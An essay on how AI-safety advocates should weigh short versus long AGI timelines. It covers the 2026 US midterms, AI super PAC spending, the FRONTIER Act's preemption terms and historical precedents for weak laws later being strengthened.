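Each argument can lead to a particular mistake. A firefighter can confuse the total danger with the amount a law could remove. In the formula, r measures only the amount a law could remove, and it has no effect if Δq is zero. Someone playing to their outs can focus on the futures in which humanity survives instead of those in which their own effort decides whether it does. Many long-timeline futures may go well without any help from advocates. Advocates may also be tempted to call the short timeline hopeless because the long one is more comfortable to plan for, much as Ord's mayor prefers the forecast in which the volcano doesn't erupt.

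The curve is only a model, and passing a law can be more like reaching a threshold, where effort achieves almost nothing until there is enough of it, and then achieves a great deal.

### Whether short-timeline work keeps options open

Option value is perhaps the most practical of Delaney's reasons. An advocate who prepares for AI in 2028 can make a new plan if it hasn't arrived by 2029, but one who prepares for 2035 can't get the time back if it arrives in 2028. Greenblatt, replying to Ord's Forethought essay, adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones and seldom does much harm there, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. A draft bill or a trained auditor, for example, would usually still be useful if AI arrived later.

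Much long-timeline work can't wait, though the argument assumes it can. Delaney concedes that building a movement takes years of sequential steps that can't be rushed at the end, and some international agreements may be the same. An organisation that starts in 2029 will have only six years of work behind it by 2035, however much money it has. Putting short timelines first also gives up the option of starting such work early enough.

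Some short-timeline tactics also do lasting damage. Ord worries that advocates will compromise their principles to please whoever is now in power. Campos argued in 2022 that short timelines justify riskier strategies, such as funding an important new organisation with good but not ideal founders rather than waiting for better ones. A commenter, alexrjl, replied that such gambles look good only to people who are overconfident about when AI will arrive, and that the benefits if it comes quickly don't make up for the harm if it doesn't. Campos still thought funders were too cautious.

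Both can be right because the risks differ. If a new organisation turns out badly, its funder loses some money and a couple of years. But an advocacy group that wrongly tells Congress AI will take over in 2027 may lose the trust it needs for a bill in 2031. Short-timeline work keeps options open only if the advocate could accept its consequences should timelines turn out to be long.

### A portfolio of timelines

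In his interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that short-timeline work has real advantages but rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two, because it overlooks how valuable slower work can be. He estimates that the risk of AI arriving before a five-year project produces results cuts the project's expected value by 20%, or perhaps by 50%. The project is still the better choice if it would otherwise achieve more than 1.25 times as much as the fast alternative, or more than twice as much if the cut is 50%. Ord thinks some slow projects would achieve 10 or 100 times as much.

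Ord's discount comes from his own forecast of about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Someone who puts that chance at 90% should require a five-year project to be ten times as good. Ord also grants that the extra value of working in a neglected field now sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

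He suspects regret distorts these choices. People avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but they don't feel the same regret over a movement they never started. A project can have been the right choice in expectation even if it fails.

Ord prefers that people specialise. He thinks governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but no individual has to cover them all. Delaney agrees that people should focus on different timelines, even if their forecasts are identical. He would have staff at AI companies and officials in key government posts concentrate on very short ones, because they can act now, and high-school students on longer ones, because they will have more influence later.

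The worked example can be extended to show why a movement should spread its effort across campaigns even if each member works on only one. If a second, faster campaign raised the chance of a timely law by 2 percentage points on a short timeline, 1 on a medium one and 0.5 on a long one, and the other numbers stayed the same, it would be worth about 0.00036. The original campaign is worth about 0.00031, so a single team should choose the faster one. A second team that joined it would repeat some of the first team's work. If that team added a fifth less than the first, it would contribute about 0.00029, so it would do better to run the slower campaign. The movement therefore works on both campaigns when each team chooses the best use of its own time.

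A large shift in the forecast can overturn that division of teams. If short timelines had a probability of 0.6, as in the earlier variation, the fast campaign would be worth about twice as much as the slow one, and the second team should join the fast campaign despite the overlap. A movement therefore has reason to move people towards fast work in response to a forecast like the AI Futures team's from November, though not necessarily all of them, since each additional team would add less.

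Campos reached a similar view despite his short timelines. He wanted large funders to consider their whole distribution of timelines and pay for some long-timeline work, such as building a safety community in China. He thought this would be too great a burden for individuals and small organisations, and that they should instead choose a year by which to have solved their part of the problem.

A small field risks putting nearly all its effort into one timeline, without anyone deciding that it should, because its members read the same forecasts and take the same career advice. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline, which would let funders see the gaps and pay people to fill them.

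In his interview with Wiblin, Ord extends his volcano example to show why governments have to plan for several dates at once. If the volcano might erupt within a year, the town has no time to build defences and needs an evacuation plan. If it might not erupt for ten years, the town should also begin the earthworks that would divert the lava. A town that made only the evacuation plan would waste any extra years it had.

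## Whether legislative advocacy pays most if AI comes later

The fourth step of the pessimistic argument is that legislative advocacy is useful mainly if AI comes later. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a campaign achieves more with extra years, but that depends on how politics changes in the meantime. Advocates and their opponents both gain skill and allies over time.

### What more time gives a campaign

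Much of a campaign's work has to happen in order. A new group hires staff, who must learn which congressional aides handle AI and earn their trust before a member will agree to sponsor a difficult bill. Persuasion is slow too. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation, of a type that works better than most, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. One meeting with a busy official probably does no more, so advocates have to come back many times.

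Political careers take even longer. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee in January, entered the House in 1995. Alex Bores, who introduced New York's RAISE Act in 2025, ran for Congress in 2026. If he had won, he would still have been in his first term at the end of 2027, but he might have held a senior committee post by 2035. He lost, which shows that donors who back a candidate for the long term also risk getting nothing.

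A hostile government may also leave office, though President Trump's successor may be no friendlier. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) profiles potential candidates including Vice President JD Vance, who said in September that AI executives' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse," and Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 and signed the weaker SB 53.

Public concern is growing as AI spreads. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. In Congress, 40 members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, compared with a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that pace, half of Congress would have done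 so by autumn 2027. But the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, who cites this count, thinks only about three members had moved on to serious action. And people who worry about AI's use of water and electricity may not care whether anyone tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

### The electoral calendar

Some of these benefits come only through elections. The dates below show the federal calendar alongside the three timelines for the full automation of AI research.

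| Date | Federal politics | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress takes office | |
| End of 2027 | No regular election since the midterms | Short |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential and congressional elections | |
| 20 January 2029 | Next president takes office | |
| End of 2035 | Four congressional and two presidential elections since the midterms | Medium |
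| End of 2045 | Nine congressional and five presidential elections since the midterms | Long |

On a short timeline, voters have already chosen everyone in Washington who could pass a law in time. Money raised for the 2028 elections can help only by making politicians nervous in advance. An advocate has to persuade the members who take office in January, and either persuade President Trump or find enough votes to override his veto. On a medium timeline, advocates have four more chances to change who sits in Congress.

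That supports the fourth step, but elections don't make Congress steadily friendlier. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War. If a Democrat who wants strong AI laws wins the presidency in 2028, Democrats' best chance to pass them may be in 2029 and 2030, and the years after that could be worse than 2027. An advocate who expects AI in 2035 therefore can't assume that legislating will be easier in 2034 than next year.

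### The November 2026 midterms

The midterms changed the politics faster than most advocates could have planned for. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1992 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). They also won the Senate, and Hashim wrote the morning after the vote that they might end up with 56 of its 100 seats (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

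AI had little effect on the result. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that it ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Hashim also thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), which would be surprising if AI had carried the Democrats to victory.

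Voters did want limits, especially on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Opponents of their development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42% of registered voters called limiting data-centre construction very important or their most important issue. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to figures quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

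These findings conflict less than they seem. Someone who votes mainly on prices will not name AI as the reason for their vote, but may still call limits on data centres very important. The ballot measures also came from places where people were already worried about data centres, some over particular projects, so the results probably overstate nationwide concern.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, draws a stronger conclusion from the results. In Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, she cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress, and says that candidates who promised AI rules won. Many did win, but so did Democrats of nearly every kind. An adviser to several Democratic campaigns told a Newsweek panel that voters were angrier about a world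 slipping out of their control than about any one thing AI was doing. A politician could answer that anger with cheaper electricity or job protection without addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

### What the political committees bought

Both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines," according to WYSU (2026).

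AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The biggest fight was the June primary for a Democratic seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry kept one well-known opponent out of the seat, and perhaps frightened others, but it did not get a representative who opposed regulation.

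By late June, safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million from groups favouring lighter rules, Fortune (2026) reported. But they were still far behind in fundraising, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and more than half of their spending had gone to the Bores race alone.

After that primary, both networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by the end of October. Its interviewees thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future entered only one competitive general-election race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline"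 and won.

The results are a poor test of what such money can do, because a committee that backs candidates who are already likely to win will have a high success rate whatever it spends. Hashim writes that the safety committees "won big," while Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost. These can both be true in an election that went so badly for Republicans, but neither shows how many votes the money moved.

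Members of Congress also respond to how much they think campaign spending can hurt them. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. This year the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was favoured but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from fear, and that the fear has faded. If so, the midterms made an AI law easier to pass, even though few people voted on the basis of AI.

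### Whether Congress will act in early 2027

Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in January. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, has named consumers' electricity costs among his priorities, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan wants independent testing of leading models and clearer rules on when companies are liable for what their AI does. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a new agency to regulate AI. Control of the committees will also let Democrats compel executives to testify without needing the president's signature.

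Hashim suspects that a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. He reasons that if Democrats have 56 Senate seats, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Republicans who have just lost badly have less reason to follow the president, and two of them, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, had already pressed for action on AI in 2026. Four votes seem within reach if every Democrat accepts whatever preemption clause the Republicans want in return.

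The president is a much larger obstacle. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 32 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, but no House Republican had joined September's appeal to postpone the recess. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because Trump hates losing, may replace the advisers who led him to a loss, and will hear fewer objections from companies preparing for a possible Democratic president, though he admits that nothing about Trump is certain. Claims Journal, which carried a Reuters report, described the odds of any AI legislation under Trump as steep.

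Social media legislation is a discouraging precedent. Congress held years of angry hearings with technology executives and passed little. In July 2024 the Senate approved a children's online safety bill 91 to 3, but House leaders never gave it a floor vote and it lapsed that winter. Corporate support wasn't enough either, since Facebook had publicly asked for regulation in 2019. AI legislation will have one advantage in January, because the leaders of both chambers will say they want it, whereas the children's bill had a friendly majority only in the Senate.

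Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill that would be politically risky for Trump to veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, raised this possibility and thought legislation was more likely than most people expected. The annual defence bill is one option, but Congress usually finishes it in December, so the rules would probably become law at the very end of 2027, when the short timeline runs out. Any grace period would delay companies' obligations into 2028.

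*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Investors seem to have taken the prospect of regulation seriously, but Reuters also attributed the fall to doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off, so it is weak evidence of how likely a law is to pass.

Hashim's forecast is plausible about Congress but too confident about the White House. A strong law in the first few months would require the president to reverse his position almost immediately, either by choice or because a crisis forced him to. A law by the end of 2028 is considerably more likely, because Democrats could try several bills and Republicans facing their own elections might want something to show voters. For someone planning only around 2027, the midterms moved a strong federal law from nearly impossible to unlikely. By the reasoning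 of the previous section, that is a large, early gain in leverage.

### What advocates lose by waiting

Organised opposition is growing too. The AI industry had no super PAC as large as Leading the Future when California's legislature was debating SB 1047 in 2024. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and by the following June it had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes $50 million of what it had raised by the end of March 2026 to large technology and AI companies.

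A campaign in 2030 would probably face richer opponents, though not necessarily more effective ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left. If the companies soften their opposition, as Hashim expects, advocates may find 2028 easier than 2024, even against better-funded opponents. Public concern could also grow faster than lobbying. We have too few years of evidence to say which one's effect on Congress is growing faster, but an estimate of leverage that assumes only advocates grow stronger is surely wrong.

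Early decisions can also limit what later advocates can do. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill, and when that failed it ordered the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI protections. If the ban had become law, it would have run until 2035, the last year of a medium timeline. Someone who had decided in 2025 to save their effort for the early 2030s would have been unable to pursue state AI laws unless Congress lifted the ban.

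The episode is only partial evidence for advocacy, since a 99 to 1 vote suggests that the ban had many opponents. But advocates chose neither the bill that posed the danger nor its timing. Trahan describes the past two years in Washington as "playing defense," and a movement can't put off that defence until a time that suits it.

Successful early laws also raise expectations. Trahan treats the state laws as a blueprint for Congress. She writes that the strong safety and transparency requirements in the summer's FRONTIER Act once seemed like the most anyone could hope for and are now the minimum that members discuss. Her co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican, so the bill also gave both parties a text to debate before the election.

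Green-Lowe also argues that an AI bill will be harder to keep up to date if it is drafted later. Legislators usually do well to wait until a new technology settles down and they understand it, but with AI, he says, new advances arrive before anyone has understood the last ones. He is probably right about the pace, but later drafters will be able to learn from existing laws. For example, they will know which incidents companies had to report under SB 53 and which, like the Hugging Face hack, they did not.

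Relationships with legislators can also become less useful over time. A group that spent 2025 and 2026 getting to know only Republican committee chairs will have to start again in January. Insisting on sponsors from both parties, as Green-Lowe advises, protects against this but makes each bill slower to negotiate. Some of that delay is worth accepting even on a short timeline, because a Democratic bill still needs support from Republican senators.

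### Whether advocates change the outcome

All of this matters only if advocacy works. Green-Lowe thinks it does, and that the AI safety field should employ more advocates than researchers. In 2025 he estimated that US AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or more than three researchers for each advocate. He argued that AI companies have incentives to release models before testing them properly, that researchers already understand this well enough, and that changing those incentives takes political effort.

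Green-Lowe's own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, wrote a model bill and spent its time explaining it to congressional staff. He says its main strategy was to have legislation ready for a crisis. He urged Congress to pass the bill at once but was not especially hopeful. Congress did not pass it, and the center failed to win the funding it sought in 2025, the year before the alarms it had been preparing for.

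That record is weak evidence of whether the center was any good, since even capable lobbyists usually fail over a short period. It also can't show that the center would have succeeded in September 2026. By then Congress had dozens of AI bills, and another draft backed by a few friendly staffers would have faced the same president.

Green-Lowe's general case for advocacy is that sophisticated organisations keep paying for it. He points to business groups that supported the 2001 tax cuts and won, and to health groups whose patients' rights bill failed when the September 11 attacks dominated the news. He thinks the health groups were unlucky and that more resources would still have improved their odds. The reasoning is sensible, but it is weak evidence because companies can waste money for years, as the super PACs may just have done.

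One reader of Green-Lowe's essays argued that AI safety advocates had already done damage by working with the Biden administration, because that alone had turned Republicans against policies on which they had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe replied that Republican opposition was real but shallow, and that any executive order is the work of one party. He thought four hours of training would stop most advocates from sounding partisan. Events since then support the critic's view of how long the opposition would last, though Republicans in the Illinois legislature readily voted for an AI safety law. Another reader suggested that companies would voluntarily adopt safety techniques once researchers invented them. Green-Lowe agreed, and said he wanted to move people out of governance research, not technical research.

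In 2026 the head of CeSIA went further, arguing that the constraint on AI safety is now political will rather than research. By political will he means what the 100 to 1,000 people who set, enforce and explain policy believe about the risk. He says companies and governments already neglect precautions that researchers understand, such as DNA screening. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the risk of AI takeover would be about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now and 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He proposes raising the ratio of advocates to researchers to at least one to one.

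He also offers a small piece of direct evidence from Canada, where a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI organised a cross-party group of members of parliament to sign a public statement about superintelligence. Parliamentary hearings followed. The effort drew attention to a subject that few others were raising there, but it has not yet led to a law.

The essay also drew objections, and its author discloses that he runs an organisation that does this kind of work. He claimed that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned extinction or similar risks, but a reader pointed out that about 7% raised loss of control. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued earlier that raising the alarm without concrete demands can make matters worse by inspiring people to start new companies and race. The CeSIA head answers that advocates now have plenty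 of such demands.

A harder objection is that political will rises without advocates when AI frightens people. The second half of 2026 lends this some support, since the Hugging Face hack, a resignation at Anthropic and an election fought mostly over other issues did more to produce strong federal bills than years of meetings had. But someone had to write those bills. The CeSIA head also recalls that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the officials he met worried only about cyberattacks, and some asked whether it was all hype. People who had already explained the wider risks to an official were better placed to explain what the news meant.

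He expects AI to make this kind of work scarcer, because AI will speed up policy research but officials will still need time, and people they trust, before they agree to anything. If he is right, an experienced advocate will be more valuable in 2033 than today, as the fourth step implies. The movement would still have to hire that person years earlier, and the Congress that opens in January will be a good place to learn the job.

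## A modest law now or a stronger law later

Advocates who want a federal AI law from the new Congress will have to decide how much to ask for. President Trump might sign a modest law in 2027, one that makes companies publish safety plans and hire auditors. A stronger law, such as one requiring a licence to train the most capable models, may have to wait for his successor in 2029. Many advocates think passing the modest law would affect the chances of the stronger one, but they disagree about whether it would help or hurt. If it had no effect, they could take the modest law and keep asking for the stronger one.

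### How a first law could affect the second

Optimists claim that legislators build on existing laws. If so, amendments should follow within a few years of a first law, and a statute that stays the same for decades would count against the claim. State legislation fits the claim so far. Illinois took California's and New York's text and added audits, and California created a system of independent assessors a year after SB 53.

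One pessimistic claim is that a modest law uses up political support. Legislators can tell voters they have dealt with AI, and donors and volunteers may move on. If so, a subject should attract fewer hearings and sponsors after a law passes than before. A related claim is that weak laws falsely reassure people. Officials citing a company's compliance as a reason to refuse further safeguards would confirm this, while an incident that exposed a law's gaps and led to a stronger law would count against it. SB 53's sponsor, at least, was not reassured, since he still wanted the stronger bill after the Hugging Face hack.

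A law's own terms can also block stronger rules, usually through preemption. Anyone can find such terms by reading the bill before it passes, and they were what people fought over most in 2026.

### The federal bargain of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from school curricula to data-centre cooling, but its core was a trade of federal safety rules for limits on states' power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the safety rules. Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents and undergo audits twice a year. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would conduct the audits, under licence from the Center for AI Standards and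 Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029.

In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would displace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would also lapse after three years, so both parties would have had to negotiate again.

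The draft drew objections from almost every side. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the technology trade group NetChoice complained that audits could expose trade secrets, while the heads of two labour unions gave the bill a "hard no." Conservative Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter." More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Democrats were split between those who wanted to bargain and those who wanted sweeping rules, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a leading House Democrat undercutting the draft within a week.

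The most useful criticism came from Bullock (2026), who called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but "net-negative as written" in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thinks federal audits would be much better than state ones. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet, and lets companies choose and pay their auditors, who may then compete by being lenient. A federal agency could write detailed rules and revoke licences. He also points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

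Bullock objected to the state laws that the draft would give up in exchange. It preempted those "specifically regulating" development, a phrase no earlier preemption law had used. He expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worried even more about future laws. States would probably want much stronger rules from 2027 to 2029 than they could have passed in 2026, and the draft would have stopped them from passing those rules.

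Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the bill. On 23 July they and the same four co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which keeps the June draft's frontier safety rules but drops most of the rest, including the three-year ban.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk |
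| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Audit of whether a company follows its plan | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Audit of whether the plan is good enough | Same companies | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Power to halt a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for 45 days, then in renewable 90-day periods |

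The biggest addition is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's training, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also make this the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. The clause follows an episode on 12 June, when the administration used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. Bullock thought the government had improvised, using powers designed for something else and giving Anthropic no due process. The bill would replace such improvisation with a procedure that courts can review, but if that procedure had a gap, officials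 could not use another power to fill it.

Several critics changed their minds. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes Bullock calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" and Encode's Nathan Calvin calling it "meaningfully better." King supports the bill but sees two gaps. A research company with no revenue could spend $20 billion and still avoid the strictest tier. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a more efficient training method could avoid the law.

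Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had campaigned against the June draft, still wanted major changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects that preemption would begin immediately and never end, while the market for auditors would take years to set up. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", which leaves some doubt about whether it would displace laws already in force, such as SB 53. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

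The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. In November, rival plans appeared in the House that would set federal minimum standards and let states keep or pass stronger laws, which the June draft would have prevented. These plans would remove most of the danger that a modest law blocks a better one. They would also give up the limit on state laws that brought Obernolte into negotiations, so sponsors who need Republican votes in the Senate may have to offer something else.

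### What preemption costs on each timeline

Suppose a law with the June draft's three-year ban takes effect on 1 July 2027 and the ban ends on 1 July 2030. On a medium timeline, states would get their powers back five and a half years before the end of 2035, which is long enough for several rounds of legislation. On a long timeline, they would have more than fifteen years. If the law's federal provisions produced a competent regulator in the meantime, a three-year ban would be a small concession.

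On a short timeline, AI would be doing all AI research six months after the ban began, and the ban would run for another two and a half years. During that time, companies would decide how to supervise automated researchers and how fast to let them work, and no state could regulate those decisions. The ban would also block Jurkovic's plan for California to impose a slowdown or pause.

Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will come imply a figure between these extremes. If the decisions fall evenly within each of his periods, the ban would cover about 21% of them. Someone who accepts the AI Futures team's November forecast could reasonably put the share above half.

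The loss is smaller than the share, though, because states could do only so much by then. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, and Illinois's audits begin the same month. A three-year ban may also be extended, which is the main danger for someone with a long timeline. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers permanent, and companies would lobby hard to keep the ban after three years without state rules.

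The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would preempt state law narrowly but with no end date. California could probably still cap the size of training runs, but not require developers to get a state licence. The lack of an end date matters more the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. In 2040, states would still be unable to require their own audits unless Congress had changed the law.

On a short timeline, the bill's drawback is its first year. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, states would have to stop enforcing their own versions at once, but companies would have until 1 July 2028 to publish a federal safety plan and hire an auditor. Without the bill, Illinois's audits would have begun six months before that deadline. The emergency power would partly compensate because it would be available from the first day, but the Secretary would have to use it without auditors' reports. Bullock also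 notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

### Whether weak laws get stronger

American drug law is the encouraging example. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines but let companies sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 a company sold a new antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir," which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been considering a stronger bill since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed one requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence that drugs work.

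The 1938 law did a lot of good even before it was strengthened. It let Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, hold up the application to sell thalidomide for more than a year by asking for better safety data, so the company never got approval to sell the drug in the United States. If campaigners in 1938 had held out for a law requiring proof of effectiveness, she might not have had that power. But the two improvements took 32 and 24 years, and each followed a disaster.

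Chemical regulation went worse. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict dangerous chemicals, but it left about 62,000 existing ones on the market without review and required the agency to choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a federal court overturned most of it. By the time Congress overhauled the act in 2016, the agency had used its main power against only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. The act is a clear case of false reassurance, because for forty years the country had a chemical safety law that could not ban asbestos.

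States helped end the stalemate. As more of them restricted chemicals on their own, manufacturers began to want a credible federal system, and they accepted stronger federal powers in exchange for some preemption of state law. AI companies are willing to negotiate now for the same reason. A modest law that preempts the states at the start would therefore give away the best leverage that advocates of a stronger law will have.

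The 2016 act generally bars states from adding restrictions on a chemical while the agency is evaluating it, which can take up to three and a half years. States can still add restrictions until the evaluation begins. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would lose that power before any federal auditor had a licence.

Air pollution law moved faster than either. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mostly funded research and gave the federal government little power over polluters. By 1970, Congress had turned it into a system of binding national standards. When Congress preempted state emissions rules for new cars in 1967, it let California apply for permission to set stricter ones, and federal standards later followed several of California's. Even so, strengthening the law took seven years, which would be too slow to help if AI timelines are short.

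Famous laws are a poor sample, since people mostly remember the ones that Congress either fixed or badly neglected. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff took a more systematic sample in *Persistence in Policy: Evidence from Close Votes* (2023), tracing more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. A policy that wins 51% of the vote probably has much the same support as one that wins 49%, so comparing narrow winners with narrow losers (a regression discontinuity design) isolates the effect of passing. He found that passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

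That gap would shrink towards zero if voters and legislators kept correcting close results, and it would be 100 points if nobody revisited them. Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence mainly to fading attention, as people stop arguing about the subject after a vote, whichever side won. He found similar persistence in data on legislation in Congress.

His result supports both sides. Passing something while people care about AI is valuable, because a proposal that narrowly fails in 2027 may well not pass for decades. But once a modest law passes, fading attention would also reduce political support for a stronger one, and a preemption clause without an end date is the kind of provision that legislators never get around to repealing. The study measures whether a policy survives, not whether legislators strengthen it, so it doesn't show which effect is larger. AI may also be an exception, because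 new models and incidents keep bringing it back into the news, which didn't happen with chemicals in 1985.

### The claim that advocacy can backfire

Some of the people most afraid of AI have argued that ordinary campaigns for regulation do harm. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse), objects to laws that advocates justify on grounds other than that risk. Suppose legislators agree to slow AI down until companies can stop chatbots from helping to make bioweapons. The companies spend $2 billion, solve that problem and go on building more capable systems. The advocates then have to explain that they were worried about a different danger all along. The legislators may feel deceived and refuse a second delay.

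The post adds that officials who hear that AI is a powerful weapon may want to own it. It also warns that advocates who stray outside their expertise, for example into cybersecurity, will make claims that experts can easily dismiss. Its author has since said that the post no longer fully represents their views.

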